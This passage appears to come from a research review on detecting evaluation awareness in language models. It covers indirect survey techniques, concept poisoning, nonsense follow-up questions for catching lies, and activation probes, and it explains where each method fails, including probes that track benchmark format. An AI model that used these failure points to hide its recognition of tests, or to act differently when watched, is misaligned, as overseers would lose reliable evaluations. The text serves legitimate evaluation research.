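It is hard to see how a word list could be both indirect and about the current prompt. Suppose a tester asked a model to label words such as "benchmark", "grading", "invoice" and "errand" as "researcher" or "customer". The scores would probably be high after every prompt, because researchers and benchmarks often appear together in text. To learn about the present conversation, the tester would have to make it one of the labels, for instance "this conversation" against "a typical conversation". The score could then differ between tests and real use, but the tester would be openly asking whether the conversation resembles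 a benchmark.

Lee and Lai's token count could partly solve this problem. The tester could instruct the model to file the conversation under "test" in half the rollouts and under "real use" in the other half, then compare the lengths of the reasoning. A model that had taken the conversation for a test might write more when told to file it as real. Every rollout would mention testing, so *r* would remain, but the model would never have to report its own view. The check on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior applies here too, since a model might deliberate longer simply because an instruction seemed dishonest.

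### Choosing between equally flattering statements

People answering a personality questionnaire usually rate statements one at a time, which makes it easy to agree with everything admirable. In a forced-choice questionnaire, they choose which of two statements fits them better. If both are equally admirable, neither choice makes them look better.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) presents such a questionnaire for models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of about 100 personality statements is for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on single adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimization program then picked 30 pairs in which the two statements describe different traits but are almost equally desirable, with ratings at most 0.18 points apart. For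 example, it paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties".

The researchers had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 invented personalities. In each role, the models answered the same 60 statements as single ratings and as 30 graded comparisons, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers measured faking as the average shift between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

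Scoring the comparisons takes some care. Someone who picks "calm" over "respectful" in every pair may be very calm or just not very respectful, and counting choices can't tell which. Okada and colleagues therefore assumed that each statement has a hidden appeal to the respondent, which depends on the trait it describes, and that the answer depends on the difference:

*signal = (appeal of the right-hand statement − appeal of the left-hand statement) / √2*

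Fitting this model to all the pairs together recovers a separate score for each trait.

With single ratings, all nine models shifted significantly in the flattering direction on all five traits. With matched pairs, the shift was significant in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait, though this slightly overstates the method's success. With 50 personalities and a strict correction for multiple tests, a shift had to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant, so some of the other 41 may be real but smaller, and the paper reports that some models still faked noticeably. The pairs also recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than the ratings did, though most correlations stayed above 0.5. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

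The experiment shows that matched pairs limit faking by models told to fake. It doesn't show that the pairs reveal what a model hides without being told to, because the models were playing characters and had nothing of their own to hide.

Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure with forced choice. The statement "This conversation is a test" would be in plain view even if a tester paired it with one that a model would find equally awkward to endorse, such as "I misread part of the task". A scoring model can combine answers to a dozen statements about a trait like calmness, but recognizing a test is a single fact about a single conversation. And if both statements were true, or both false, an honest model would have no correct choice, so the answers would not yield a rate of recognition. Forced choice looks more useful for measuring a model's general attitude to oversight, where a dozen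 statements are easy to write.

### Training a model to give itself away

In *Concept Poisoning*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues create the link between an innocent answer and the sensitive subject themselves. They imagine a model whose training data subtly associates friendly AI systems with green and hostile ones with blue, and a tester who regularly asks for its favorite color. If the answer changes from green to blue, the tester should investigate. A model that would lie about its intentions might not realize what its answer reveals.

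In their first experiment, they trained GPT-4.1-mini to answer rudely whenever a message began with a trigger word. They then trained it to start its answer with "TT" whenever the text it was given was rude. This second stage never included the trigger or a rude reply from the model. On 100 new factual questions, the probability of "TT" as the first token rose when the trigger was present, before the model had written anything rude. That probability separated rude from normal replies with an AUROC of 0.79. A control copy trained to link "TT" with excessive enthusiasm showed no such rise, so the token was tracking rudeness rather than unusual behavior in general.

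For evaluation awareness, they trained GPT-4.1 to link the token "esk" with evaluation and "elm" with deployment. Using examples of tests and real requests would have taught the model the researchers' own idea of what a test looks like. They used texts that discuss evaluation and deployment as subjects instead, such as articles to summarize. Then they gave the model prompts from well-known benchmarks and from real use, and compared the probabilities of the two tokens at the start of its answer:

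*score = P("elm") − P("esk")*

A score above a threshold counted as "deployment". With a tuned threshold, the method classified about 65% of the prompts correctly. Role-playing prompts were the main exception. GPT-4.1 also gave uncertain answers about those when asked directly, so incorrect labels may explain some of the errors.

In the decisive control, which swapped the tokens so that "esk" stood for deployment and "elm" for evaluation, accuracy fell to 50%. Before this training, GPT-4.1 was already biased towards "esk" on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, which happened to raise accuracy in the first arrangement. If the bias helped the first arrangement about as much as it hurt the second, the trained link alone would give perhaps 57% or 58% accuracy. Even tokens with obvious meanings, "deploy" and "eval", gave a weak signal, with 67% accuracy.

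The method can work much better on other subjects. The team trained GPT-4.1 to link a nonsense token with Australia, then had it play a guessing game in which it could reply only "OK". In half the games, one clue was that the animal lays eggs, which pointed to the echidna. The token's probability was around one in ten billion, yet it separated those games from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.99. A tester can evidently detect something that a model never states. However, the training texts also contained hints about countries without naming them, so they were much more similar to the game than articles about evaluation are to a mathematics problem.

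Betley and colleagues stopped the project because results outside toy settings were weak, exploring the range of possible tokens and training texts would have taken many experiments, and they lacked a good deceptive model to test the method on. For evaluation awareness, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to use a section sign might now serve as that test model. Simpler methods also seemed hard to beat, such as comparing how likely an untrained model is to begin its answer with "evaluation" or "deployment". However, a similar approach gave no usable signal for most models in the 2025 comparison of black-box methods.

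The most serious objection is that the training changes the model. When researchers tried to make a model believe it was in deployment using a related method, the training made it more likely to call things evaluations, whichever token they inserted. A tester would then be measuring the awareness of a model that nobody plans to release, and probably overestimating it. A developer could include the link in the main training from the start, so that the released model has it too, but that is a large commitment for a method at 65%.

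### Nonsense questions after a lie

An older experiment suggests that models may already have such links without anyone training them in. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the same 48 yes/no questions to follow up on any statement that might be a lie. Some questions concerned lying, some asked about simple facts and some had no answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation and fed the 48 answers into a simple classifier. To train and test the classifier, they used separate portions of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers.

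GPT-3.5 produced the lies and never admitted to one when asked "Did you just lie?", but the classifier distinguished its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly. The classifier also worked on several models it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Alpaca and 0.80 for Vicuna. It was weaker when the model's role gave it a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, as with a salesperson hiding a defect (0.76), and did worse than guessing when the model falsely agreed with a user's suggestion (0.42). Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised that last figure to 0.74. Different settings also needed different cutoffs, which a tester can choose only with labeled examples.

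Nobody knows why the nonsense questions work. Betley and colleagues speculate that ordinary training text may have linked truth and falsehood with irrelevant features. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the classifier's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. When they replaced a truthful model's answers with false ones, the classifier still rated it as honest. The classifier seems to detect a disposition to lie, which is usually but not always present when a model has just lied.

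A tester could try the same approach on evaluation awareness. Pacchiardi and colleagues instructed models to lie, but the tester would instead state in half of the training prompts that the conversation is a test, and then apply the classifier to tests without that statement. The prompts should otherwise be identical, because the topic of a conversation may also affect the answers to nonsense questions. Even then, the classifier might learn only to detect the statement.

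A question that leaves out the word "test" can still arouse suspicion. The question about the user's motive made models suspicious, and one about purple breezes is stranger. Asking each question in a separate copy at least keeps the model from seeing a questionnaire. Concept poisoning has an advantage here because the tester adds nothing to the prompt and reads the probabilities before the model writes anything.

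### Belief about this prompt or a general association

A measure can reflect a model's belief about the current prompt only if it meets two conditions. The tester must take the measurement while that prompt is in the model's context, and the result must change when the model's belief changes and everything else stays the same. Most of these designs, in their usual form, fail the first condition.

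| Method | What the tester reads | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement experiment | Change in a rating when testers back a proposal | Attitude toward testers |
| Word association test | Which words the model pairs | Associations from training |
| Matched forced choice | Which of two statements fits better | General traits or attitudes |
| Concept poisoning | Probability of a trained token after the prompt | Belief about the prompt, in a retrained model |
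| Unrelated follow-up questions | Pattern of answers after the conversation | Possibly belief about the conversation, but untested for evaluation |

Concept poisoning and unrelated questions meet the first condition, but neither has clearly met the second. A mathematics problem could raise the probability of "esk" because the word "evaluation" often appears near mathematics problems, even if the model has formed no view about who sent this one. A tester could check for this by keeping the problem fixed and changing only its apparent source, such as by placing it in a parent's message about a child's homework. If the signal changed with the source, it would probably reflect a belief about the conversation. If the signal stayed the same, the tester would have measured an association that a word list could measure more easily.

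## How accurate the survey methods have been with people

None of these designs has a track record on evaluation awareness, but researchers have used them on people for decades and have checked their accuracy in three ways. They have compared estimates with official records, such as election results, asked about traits that practically nobody has, so that any rate well above zero must be an error, and tested whether indirect questions yield higher rates of disapproved behavior than direct ones. Official records are the most convincing test but are seldom available for sensitive behavior. Most of the published evidence comes from comparisons with direct questions, which can show that two methods disagree but not which is right.

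### A vote that people misreported

In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before had found only 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted no. Many people had probably been unwilling to tell a pollster that they opposed the amendment, since the poll was not similarly wrong about anything else on the ballot.

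Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used this vote to test four methods. They sampled 2,655 people from the official record of who had voted in 19 counties where the no vote was unusually high for such Republican areas, at 65.3% overall. Interviewers telephoned these people and asked how they had voted, usually with one or two indirect questions followed by the direct one.

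When asked directly, 30% said they had voted no and 45% said yes, while 19% refused to answer or said they didn't know. Among those who named a side, 40% said they had voted no, about 25 points below the actual share.

The list experiment did little better. Its four control items included paying union dues and giving money to a Tea Party candidate, and the extra item was a yes vote on the amendment. Adding that item raised the average count from 1.54 to 2.11, so an estimated 56% had voted yes and 44% no. About 15% of the people with the short list had done none of the four things. With the long list, such a person who had voted no could answer truthfully only by saying zero, which revealed the vote.

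In the endorsement experiment, interviewers asked people to rate the state's governor, and told half of them that the governor had campaigned for the amendment. That half's average rating was only 0.11 points worse on a five-point scale, and the researchers needed a statistical model to convert this difference into a vote share.

For randomized response, people tossed a coin in private and said yes if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes. Heads should account for 50 points of that, and the other 18.5 points should come from the half who tossed tails. So an estimated 37% voted yes and 63% voted no, about two points from the actual vote.

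Rosenfeld and colleagues also estimated the no vote in each county and compared it with the official count. The table gives the average error across the 19 counties, in percentage points, and the root mean square error, which combines bias and noise. Both use answers weighted to represent the counties' voters.

| Method | Respondents | Average error | Root mean square error | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
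| Direct question | 2,655 | −23.6 | 24.2 | 19% |
| List experiment | 1,352 | −14.9 | 16.8 | about 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | +6.9 | 11.8 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | 943 | +4.0 | 7.5 | 13% |

The direct question was off by more than 20 points in most counties. The endorsement experiment had a small average error but was the noisiest method. With 940 people per method, its standard error was about twice that of randomized response. Its accuracy also depended on the statistical model. When the researchers analyzed those smaller samples without allowing for differences between counties, the typical estimate was 52%, or 13 points too low.

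The list failed Blair and Imai's test for design effects (*p* = 0.003), which may explain part of its error. Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't say why it failed.

Randomized response gave the closest estimate, but some of that may be luck. Respondents had practiced the method on the question of whether they had voted in the election. All of them had, so the correct answer was yes however the coin landed, but about 8% said no. When interviewers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. If the same share had treated the toss for the real question as heads and said yes because of it, the survey answers would imply that about 90% had voted no. Rosenfeld and colleagues made a different assumption about these respondents and got 54.9%. One correction is above the true figure and the other is below it, so the close match depends on what people did with their coins,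 which nobody observed.

Mistaken "no" answers also happened to push the estimate toward the truth in this survey, because each percentage point of them raises the estimated no vote by two points. The researchers checked whether the estimate was higher in counties where more people had got the practice question wrong, and found no such pattern. But they surveyed so few people in most counties that they could easily have missed one.

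The response rate was 5.3%, and the researchers had picked counties where they expected people to hide their votes, so the ranking of the four methods might differ elsewhere. Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld (2020), in *Sensitive Survey Questions with Auxiliary Information*, note that some comparisons with known facts have favored indirect questions, while others have been less favorable. They show that official totals can also improve the estimates. Adding the county results to their analysis reduced the error of their predictions for individual precincts by up to 60%. A tester has no comparable total for how often a model recognizes tests.

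### Two errors that can cancel

A survey method can miss people who have the trait and can wrongly count people who don't. Let *π* again be the true rate, *n* the share of people with the trait whom the method misses, and *f* the share of people without it whom the method counts. Then

*estimate = π × (1 − n) + (1 − π) × f*

Indirect questions are meant to lower *n*, which raises the estimate. But the estimate also rises when *f* rises, and that makes the method worse. Researchers who treat the higher estimate of a disapproved behavior as more accurate are making the more-is-better assumption, which in effect takes *f* to be zero. For admired behavior, such as voting, they treat the lower estimate as more accurate.

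Suppose that 5% of people have a trait and half of them deny it when asked directly. The direct estimate is 2.5%. An indirect method that makes nobody more honest, but wrongly counts 5% of the people without the trait, would give 7.25%. The added 4.75 points are all false positives, but the more-is-better assumption would treat them as hidden behavior that the method uncovered. The indirect estimate is 2.25 points too high, almost as far from the truth as the direct one. The rarer the trait, the more people can be wrongly counted, so a higher estimate is weakest as evidence when the true rate is low.

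Kuhn and Vivyan (2020) had official records showing whether each of their respondents in New Zealand and London had voted, so they could examine voters and nonvoters separately. According to Wolter and Diekmann, the list experiment did not get more nonvoters to admit that they hadn't voted, but it wrongly counted more voters as nonvoters than direct questioning did. The list estimate of turnout was still closer to the official figure than the direct estimate was, so anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the list had worked.

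Comparing an estimate with an official total therefore doesn't establish a method's accuracy either, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. The Mississippi researchers couldn't rule this out because they knew how each county had voted but not how each respondent had.

### Traits that nobody has

If the true rate of something is zero, the estimate consists entirely of people counted by mistake. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested the crosswise model this way. In this model, respondents say only whether their answers to two questions are the same. The survey asked whether people had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are extremely rare in the countries studied, but the estimates were 8% and 5%. Höglinger and Jann (2018) checked answers against individual records and found that the crosswise model wrongly counted more than 10% of people.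 The older forms of randomized response did not have this problem in their study.

Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with the same two questions and one about dengue fever. They surveyed 2,607 students at a German university and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, and randomly gave each person the direct questions, the crosswise model or one of two lists. All six crosswise estimates were significantly above zero, ranging from 5.2% to 14.7% and averaging 10.7%.

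Carelessness explains part of this in the Swiss panel, where 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions. Their false positive rate was about 13 points higher than that of people who took longer. Even the direct questions produced estimates of 2% to 3% in this panel. But among the students, those who hurried did no worse than the rest.

The students' estimates were too high mainly because of the unrelated questions. The crosswise formula requires the exact share of people for whom the unrelated statement is true, and the researchers had calculated it from the calendar and the usual distribution of house numbers. When they asked a separate group these questions directly, the answers didn't always match the calculated shares. About 20% of fathers should have a birthday between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 27% of the students and 30% of the Swiss panel said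 their father did. With the measured shares in the formula, the students' estimates were no longer significantly different from zero. The Swiss estimates also fell sharply, though not to zero.

Neither group reported much trouble when asked. People rated their understanding of the crosswise procedure at more than 4.5 out of 5, and fewer than 5% admitted to answering at random. Excluding these respondents hardly changed the estimates.

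The lists did much better on the same items. Five of the six estimates were not significantly different from zero, and neither was the average. The exception was an estimate of 9.6% for organ transplants in the Swiss panel. However, if the control items vary as much as they do in a typical survey, each estimate would have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so a single list could easily miss a false-positive rate of 5%. The average over all the items is better evidence than any single estimate.

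### What hundreds of comparisons can show

Comparisons with direct questions are much more common, and several teams have pooled them. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) combined 246 results from 54 studies and found that list estimates were on average 8.9 percentage points higher than direct ones. The difference varied with the culture of the country, the number of control items and whether people admire or disapprove of the subject. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021) pooled 303 estimates from 89 articles and also found that lists usually moved answers in the expected direction, but the results varied too much between studies to give confidence that a list would work in the next one. Every included study relied on the more-is-better assumption.

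The crosswise model shows a smaller difference. Schnell and Thomas (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared it with direct questions on 141 items and found that its estimates were 4.88 points higher on average. If 10% of respondents answer at random, the crosswise estimate for a rare trait rises by about 5 points even if nobody answers more honestly. The average difference is also no larger than the error Wolter and Diekmann found for traits nobody had. Random answers may not fully explain the difference, though, because Schnell and Thomas found larger differences among highly educated groups, such as students, whom one would expect to follow the instructions better than most people.

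Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted by the end of 2017, including unpublished ones. They analyzed 264 for which they had both a list and a direct estimate, and separated them by subject. In the table, a negative number means that people reported the trait less often when asked directly, and a positive number means they reported it more often.

| Subject | Expected error in direct answers | Direct minus list, in points | Studies |
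|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too low | −8 | 19 |
| Turnout | Too high | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 | 12 |
| Criticism of an authoritarian government | Too low | −8 | 13 |
| Support for an authoritarian government | Too high | +14 | 21 |

Fear of the authorities seems to make people hide their views more than embarrassment does. People in authoritarian countries claimed considerably more support for their government when asked directly than when asked through a list. For prejudice, the subject of the first list experiment in political science, the average differences between the two methods were small, and for race the list gave a lower rate than direct questions. This surprised the researchers. Either people were not hiding much prejudice from interviewers, or the lists failed to detect it.

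Individual results also vary widely around the averages. Across all subjects where researchers expected direct answers to be too low, the list estimate averaged about 3.5 points higher than the direct one, according to the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. But the predicted range for a new study runs from 19 points below the direct estimate to 26 points above it.

Random answers pull a list estimate toward 50% from either side, so the 14-point difference on support for authoritarian governments doesn't rule out the false-positive objection, even though the list gave the lower rate there. If 85% of people truly support their government and 20% of answers are random, the list estimate will be 78%, and researchers may mistake the 7-point drop for more honest answers. Careless answers can therefore make the list method appear to work for common, officially approved opinions as well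 as for rare, disapproved traits.

Answers to a list and a direct question can also differ for other reasons. Blair and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of concealment only if people skip both questions equally often, the order of the questions doesn't matter, the wording is equivalent, and both samples come from the same population. Even then, the difference doesn't capture ordinary forgetting. Surveys have often found turnout 10 to 15 points above the official figure, and Blair and colleagues think at most a small part of that error comes from people hiding the truth.

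### Why lists succeed in some surveys and fail in others

In the German and Swiss surveys, lists hardly ever gave false positives for a trait that nobody had. Riambau and Ostwald found the opposite in interviews with 1,249 people in Singapore. Some people heard four harmless statements, and others heard the same four plus a false one, that the prime minister had invited them to dinner the following week. The average count was 1.72 in the first group and 1.85 in the second, which would imply that 13% of people had been invited.

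Almost all the increase came from people with little schooling. Among those with a primary education or less, the average rose from 1.49 to 2.08, although this group had only 146 people. Among those with a college education, the average was 1.74 on both lists. Data from an earlier American survey showed a similar pattern, and when the results were pooled with three earlier studies, the false statement raised the count by about 8 points. That is nearly as large as the average advantage Li and Van den Noortgate found for lists over direct questions.

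Education may explain much of the disagreement between the Singapore and German results, since nearly all the German respondents had qualified for university. It doesn't explain the Swiss results, because only a quarter of that panel had such a qualification and many people rushed. Careless respondents may have chosen their numbers differently across the surveys. Someone who picks the middle of the scale will give a higher number on the longer list, which raises the estimate, while someone who always answers "2" won't affect the difference between the lists. The noise of list experiments could account for the rest.

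People can also distort their answers to a list on purpose, which lowers the estimate. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 people in Spain how many of several groups they felt antipathy toward. The control items were labor unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the sensitive item was immigrants. Among respondents on the political left, adding immigrants to the list lowered the average count, which produced an estimate of −11%, compared with 5% when interviewers asked directly.

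Miscounting or haste can't easily explain the negative estimate, because it appeared only among left-leaning respondents, who spent at least as much extra time on the longer list as others did. Rinken and colleagues suspect that some of these respondents lowered their whole count so that nobody could think they disliked immigrants. The evidence is weak, since the estimate is significant only at the 90% level. The list also passed Blair and Imai's test for design effects, so the test may not detect this problem.

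If this is what happened, the list format created the difficulty, because respondents can clearly reject the sensitive item only by giving a low total, whereas a direct question lets them reject it in plain words. This could help explain why Ehler and colleagues found disappointing results on the most sensitive subjects, and why lists rarely reveal prejudice.

### Anonymous answers without the noise

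In the most informative recent comparison, *Unbiased and Accurate* (2025), Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud asked 8,385 people in Egypt, most of them women in their twenties or thirties, whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each person answered directly, through a pair of lists, and on an unsigned slip of paper. The respondent folded the slip and mixed it with others in a transparent bag, so neither the interviewer nor the researchers could tell whose it was.

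| | Direct question | Lists | Ballot bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.7% | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| Women | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

No official record was available to check these estimates against. But the lists and the bag can go wrong in different ways, because putting a slip in a bag involves no counting. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of concealment than a single high estimate would be.

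The bag estimate was also far more precise than the list estimate, whose standard error was 3.4 times as large for men and 7.8 times as large for women. This mattered because the researchers wanted to know whether a jobs program reduced the desire to migrate. According to the ballots, it lowered the rate among men by 5 points, while the direct question showed a drop of 2.4 points and the lists showed no detectable effect.

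The two methods gave matching averages but did not count all the same people. The slips recorded each respondent's gender and a few details of their place in the study, so the researchers could estimate the overlap. Of the women who said yes on the slip, only about 23% also counted the statement on the list. The list's average for women was still right, so it must have counted about as many other women by mistake as it missed.

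The survey team lost some of the bags, and with them about 9% of the answers. For a model, the bag would have the same weakness as the die, since a tester can rerun the transcript. But the comparison suggests people don't need a noisy question to be honest, as long as they believe nobody can trace the answer to them.

### Which of these errors a model would share

Small samples are the easiest problem to avoid. According to the errata to Blair and colleagues' article, a list given to 1,000 respondents is more accurate overall than a direct question only if the direct question is wrong by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold falls to 3.9 points. The same calculation gives about 1.8 points for 10,000 rollouts of a single prompt. However, more rollouts do not reduce false positives.

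The carelessness that spoiled the Swiss answers should be rarer with models, because they don't rush through a questionnaire and they process the instructions every time. Other response habits, such as favoring the first option or the middle of a scale, could still distort the estimate in the same way. The other main cause of error in the crosswise surveys was assuming the wrong rate for the unrelated questions, which the random ticket numbers described earlier would avoid.

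Misunderstanding is a more serious concern. In Singapore, the people with the least education made most of the errors. Smaller models may likewise make more errors than larger ones, though nobody appears to have tested this. A tester who compared a small model with a large one could then mistake a difference in skill for a difference in awareness. Asking the model whether it understood is unlikely to help, given how confident the Swiss respondents were. A placebo item in a list, or an anchor question in the crosswise model, would measure the error directly. Rosenfeld and colleagues believe their practice question helped people follow the coin procedure. A tester could include one too, though it would make the exchange look even more like a test.

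A model would share people's distrust only if it had a reason to. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport a sensitive fact only if they have in mind some person or group who they think could learn the answer and prefers a particular one, and if they expect to suffer for giving a different answer. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question may be good enough. A model might well think of its developer as the one who learns the answer. It is much less clear that the model believes its developer would prefer to hear "no", since developers also train models to be honest and some openly invite them to say when they suspect a test.

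The survey results give reason not to assume that people are hiding their answers. All 264 list experiments covered subjects on which researchers expected people to misreport, but those on prejudice showed almost no sign of misreporting.

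## Reading recognition from the model's activations

The methods so far infer recognition from what a model writes, chooses or is about to write. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and after every layer each token has a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use. If the model recognizes a test and acts on it, that information must be somewhere in those numbers, even if it never appears in the written reasoning.

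Reading the activations adds nothing to the prompt, so it can't create *r*, the suspicion that a question arouses. It also gives every rollout its own score, but establishing what that score measures is much harder.

### From 16 pairs of prompts to a score

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from only 16 pairs of prompts, which Hua and colleagues had written for an earlier study. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers ran both through the model, recorded the activations of the last token at a given layer, and averaged the differences:

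*v = average over the pairs of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")*

Dividing *v* by its own length gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The score of a new prompt *x* shows how far its last-token activations, *a(x)*, lie along that direction:

*s(x) = a(x) · v / |v|*

The dot means multiplying each number in *a(x)* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the products. With this arrangement, a low score suggests a test and a high score suggests real use. To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, the tester needs to set a threshold using prompts with known labels. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

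Each layer has its own direction, so the tester also has to choose a layer. Other researchers let an algorithm learn the weights from hundreds of labeled prompts. Either way, a probe detects whatever differs between the two groups of prompts, which may or may not be the model's recognition of a test.

### Above 0.7 in six models

Heidari and colleagues applied this recipe to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 real user messages from WildChat and 100 items from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten different samples. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. Random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

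The paper chooses the best layer using results on the test prompts, which inflates the probe's reported performance. At several layers of the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5. In Nemotron, the largest model, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then settled near chance. A tester who had to choose a layer in advance could easily have picked one where the probe was useless.

The probe also failed to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of the response stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. However, the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 94% of each model's responses, so the probe had little to predict.

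Steering gave a clearer result. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether the output changes. Heidari and colleagues tried this on four of the models. In three of them, steering toward the "AI evaluator" side raised the judge's average rating, which runs from 0 to 3. The largest rise was about 0.7 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one. The direction is therefore related to talking about tests, but this doesn't show that a model uses it without steering.

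### A label for the prompt is not a label for the model

Most researchers label prompts by source, counting those from benchmarks as tests and those from logs of real chats as deployment. These labels may not match what the model recognized, even when they are correct about the prompts. For example, a model might mistake a benchmark question about French history for a student's homework, but the prompt would still be labeled a test. Some of the WildChat users whose messages are labeled deployment may also be testing the chatbot.

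When the prompt states the situation, as in the 16 pairs, the labels come closer to describing the model's belief, because the model has at least read the statement. But a probe trained on these prompts may respond to words like "evaluator" and miss a conclusion the model draws from subtler evidence.

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem took their labels from passages in the models' reasoning text that mention a test. These labels capture recognition during the task, but they miss every case in which the model recognized the test without saying so, which are the cases a tester wants a probe for.

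### Does the signal grow with the model?

In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness, as measured by probes, rises with model size according to a power law, though they typically tested only one or two sizes from each model family. If larger models do recognize more tests, the problem will get worse as models improve.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes per family and found no such curve. Manek built the probes from 203 synthetic pairs of prompts and tested them on 400 questions, half from evaluation-like and half from deployment-like situations. Manek also asked each model to classify the same questions. In the table, a depth near 0 means the best layer is one of the first, and a depth near 1 means it is one of the last.

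| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Depth of that layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
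| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

As the models grow, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen, and falls in Gemma. The highest value, 0.873, came from Llama 3.2 1B, which gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions and did no better than guessing on those.

The probe's success at a depth of 0.02 in Qwen 2.5 14B shows only that the two groups of questions use different words, not that the model understood the situation. That depth is the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek recorded the activations before each layer did its work. At that point the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token and has not yet processed how the tokens relate to one another. Manek then averaged the scores over the whole prompt. Manek cautiously suggests a different explanation, that larger models represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly,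 which makes it available in earlier layers.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six models with up to about 14 billion parameters classify prompts and explain their answers, to see what the models relied on. In models under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the largest models, that share fell to about 60%, while the share that involved recalling a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. A method that traces an answer back to individual tokens gave consistent results. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

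Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the explanations may not describe what drove the answers, and six models is a small sample. But if small models do rely on format, a probe on their activations may detect little besides format.

### The format of a benchmark

Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with lettered options or a tidy word problem, while real users write in many ways. A probe trained only on benchmark questions and real chats can therefore separate them by layout alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying format and purpose independently.

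The ordinary tests came from three well-known benchmarks and the ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. For the unusual combinations, Devbunova had another model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions. The tests in a casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark built on dialogues. Devbunova trained one probe only on the ordinary prompts and another on all four groups, in which format did not reveal the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

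| Prompts | Probe trained on ordinary prompts | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard kind of probe misclassified almost all the prompts in both unusual groups. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the ordinary prompts. A formal tone isn't the cause either, because when the other model rewrote real requests in academic language without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

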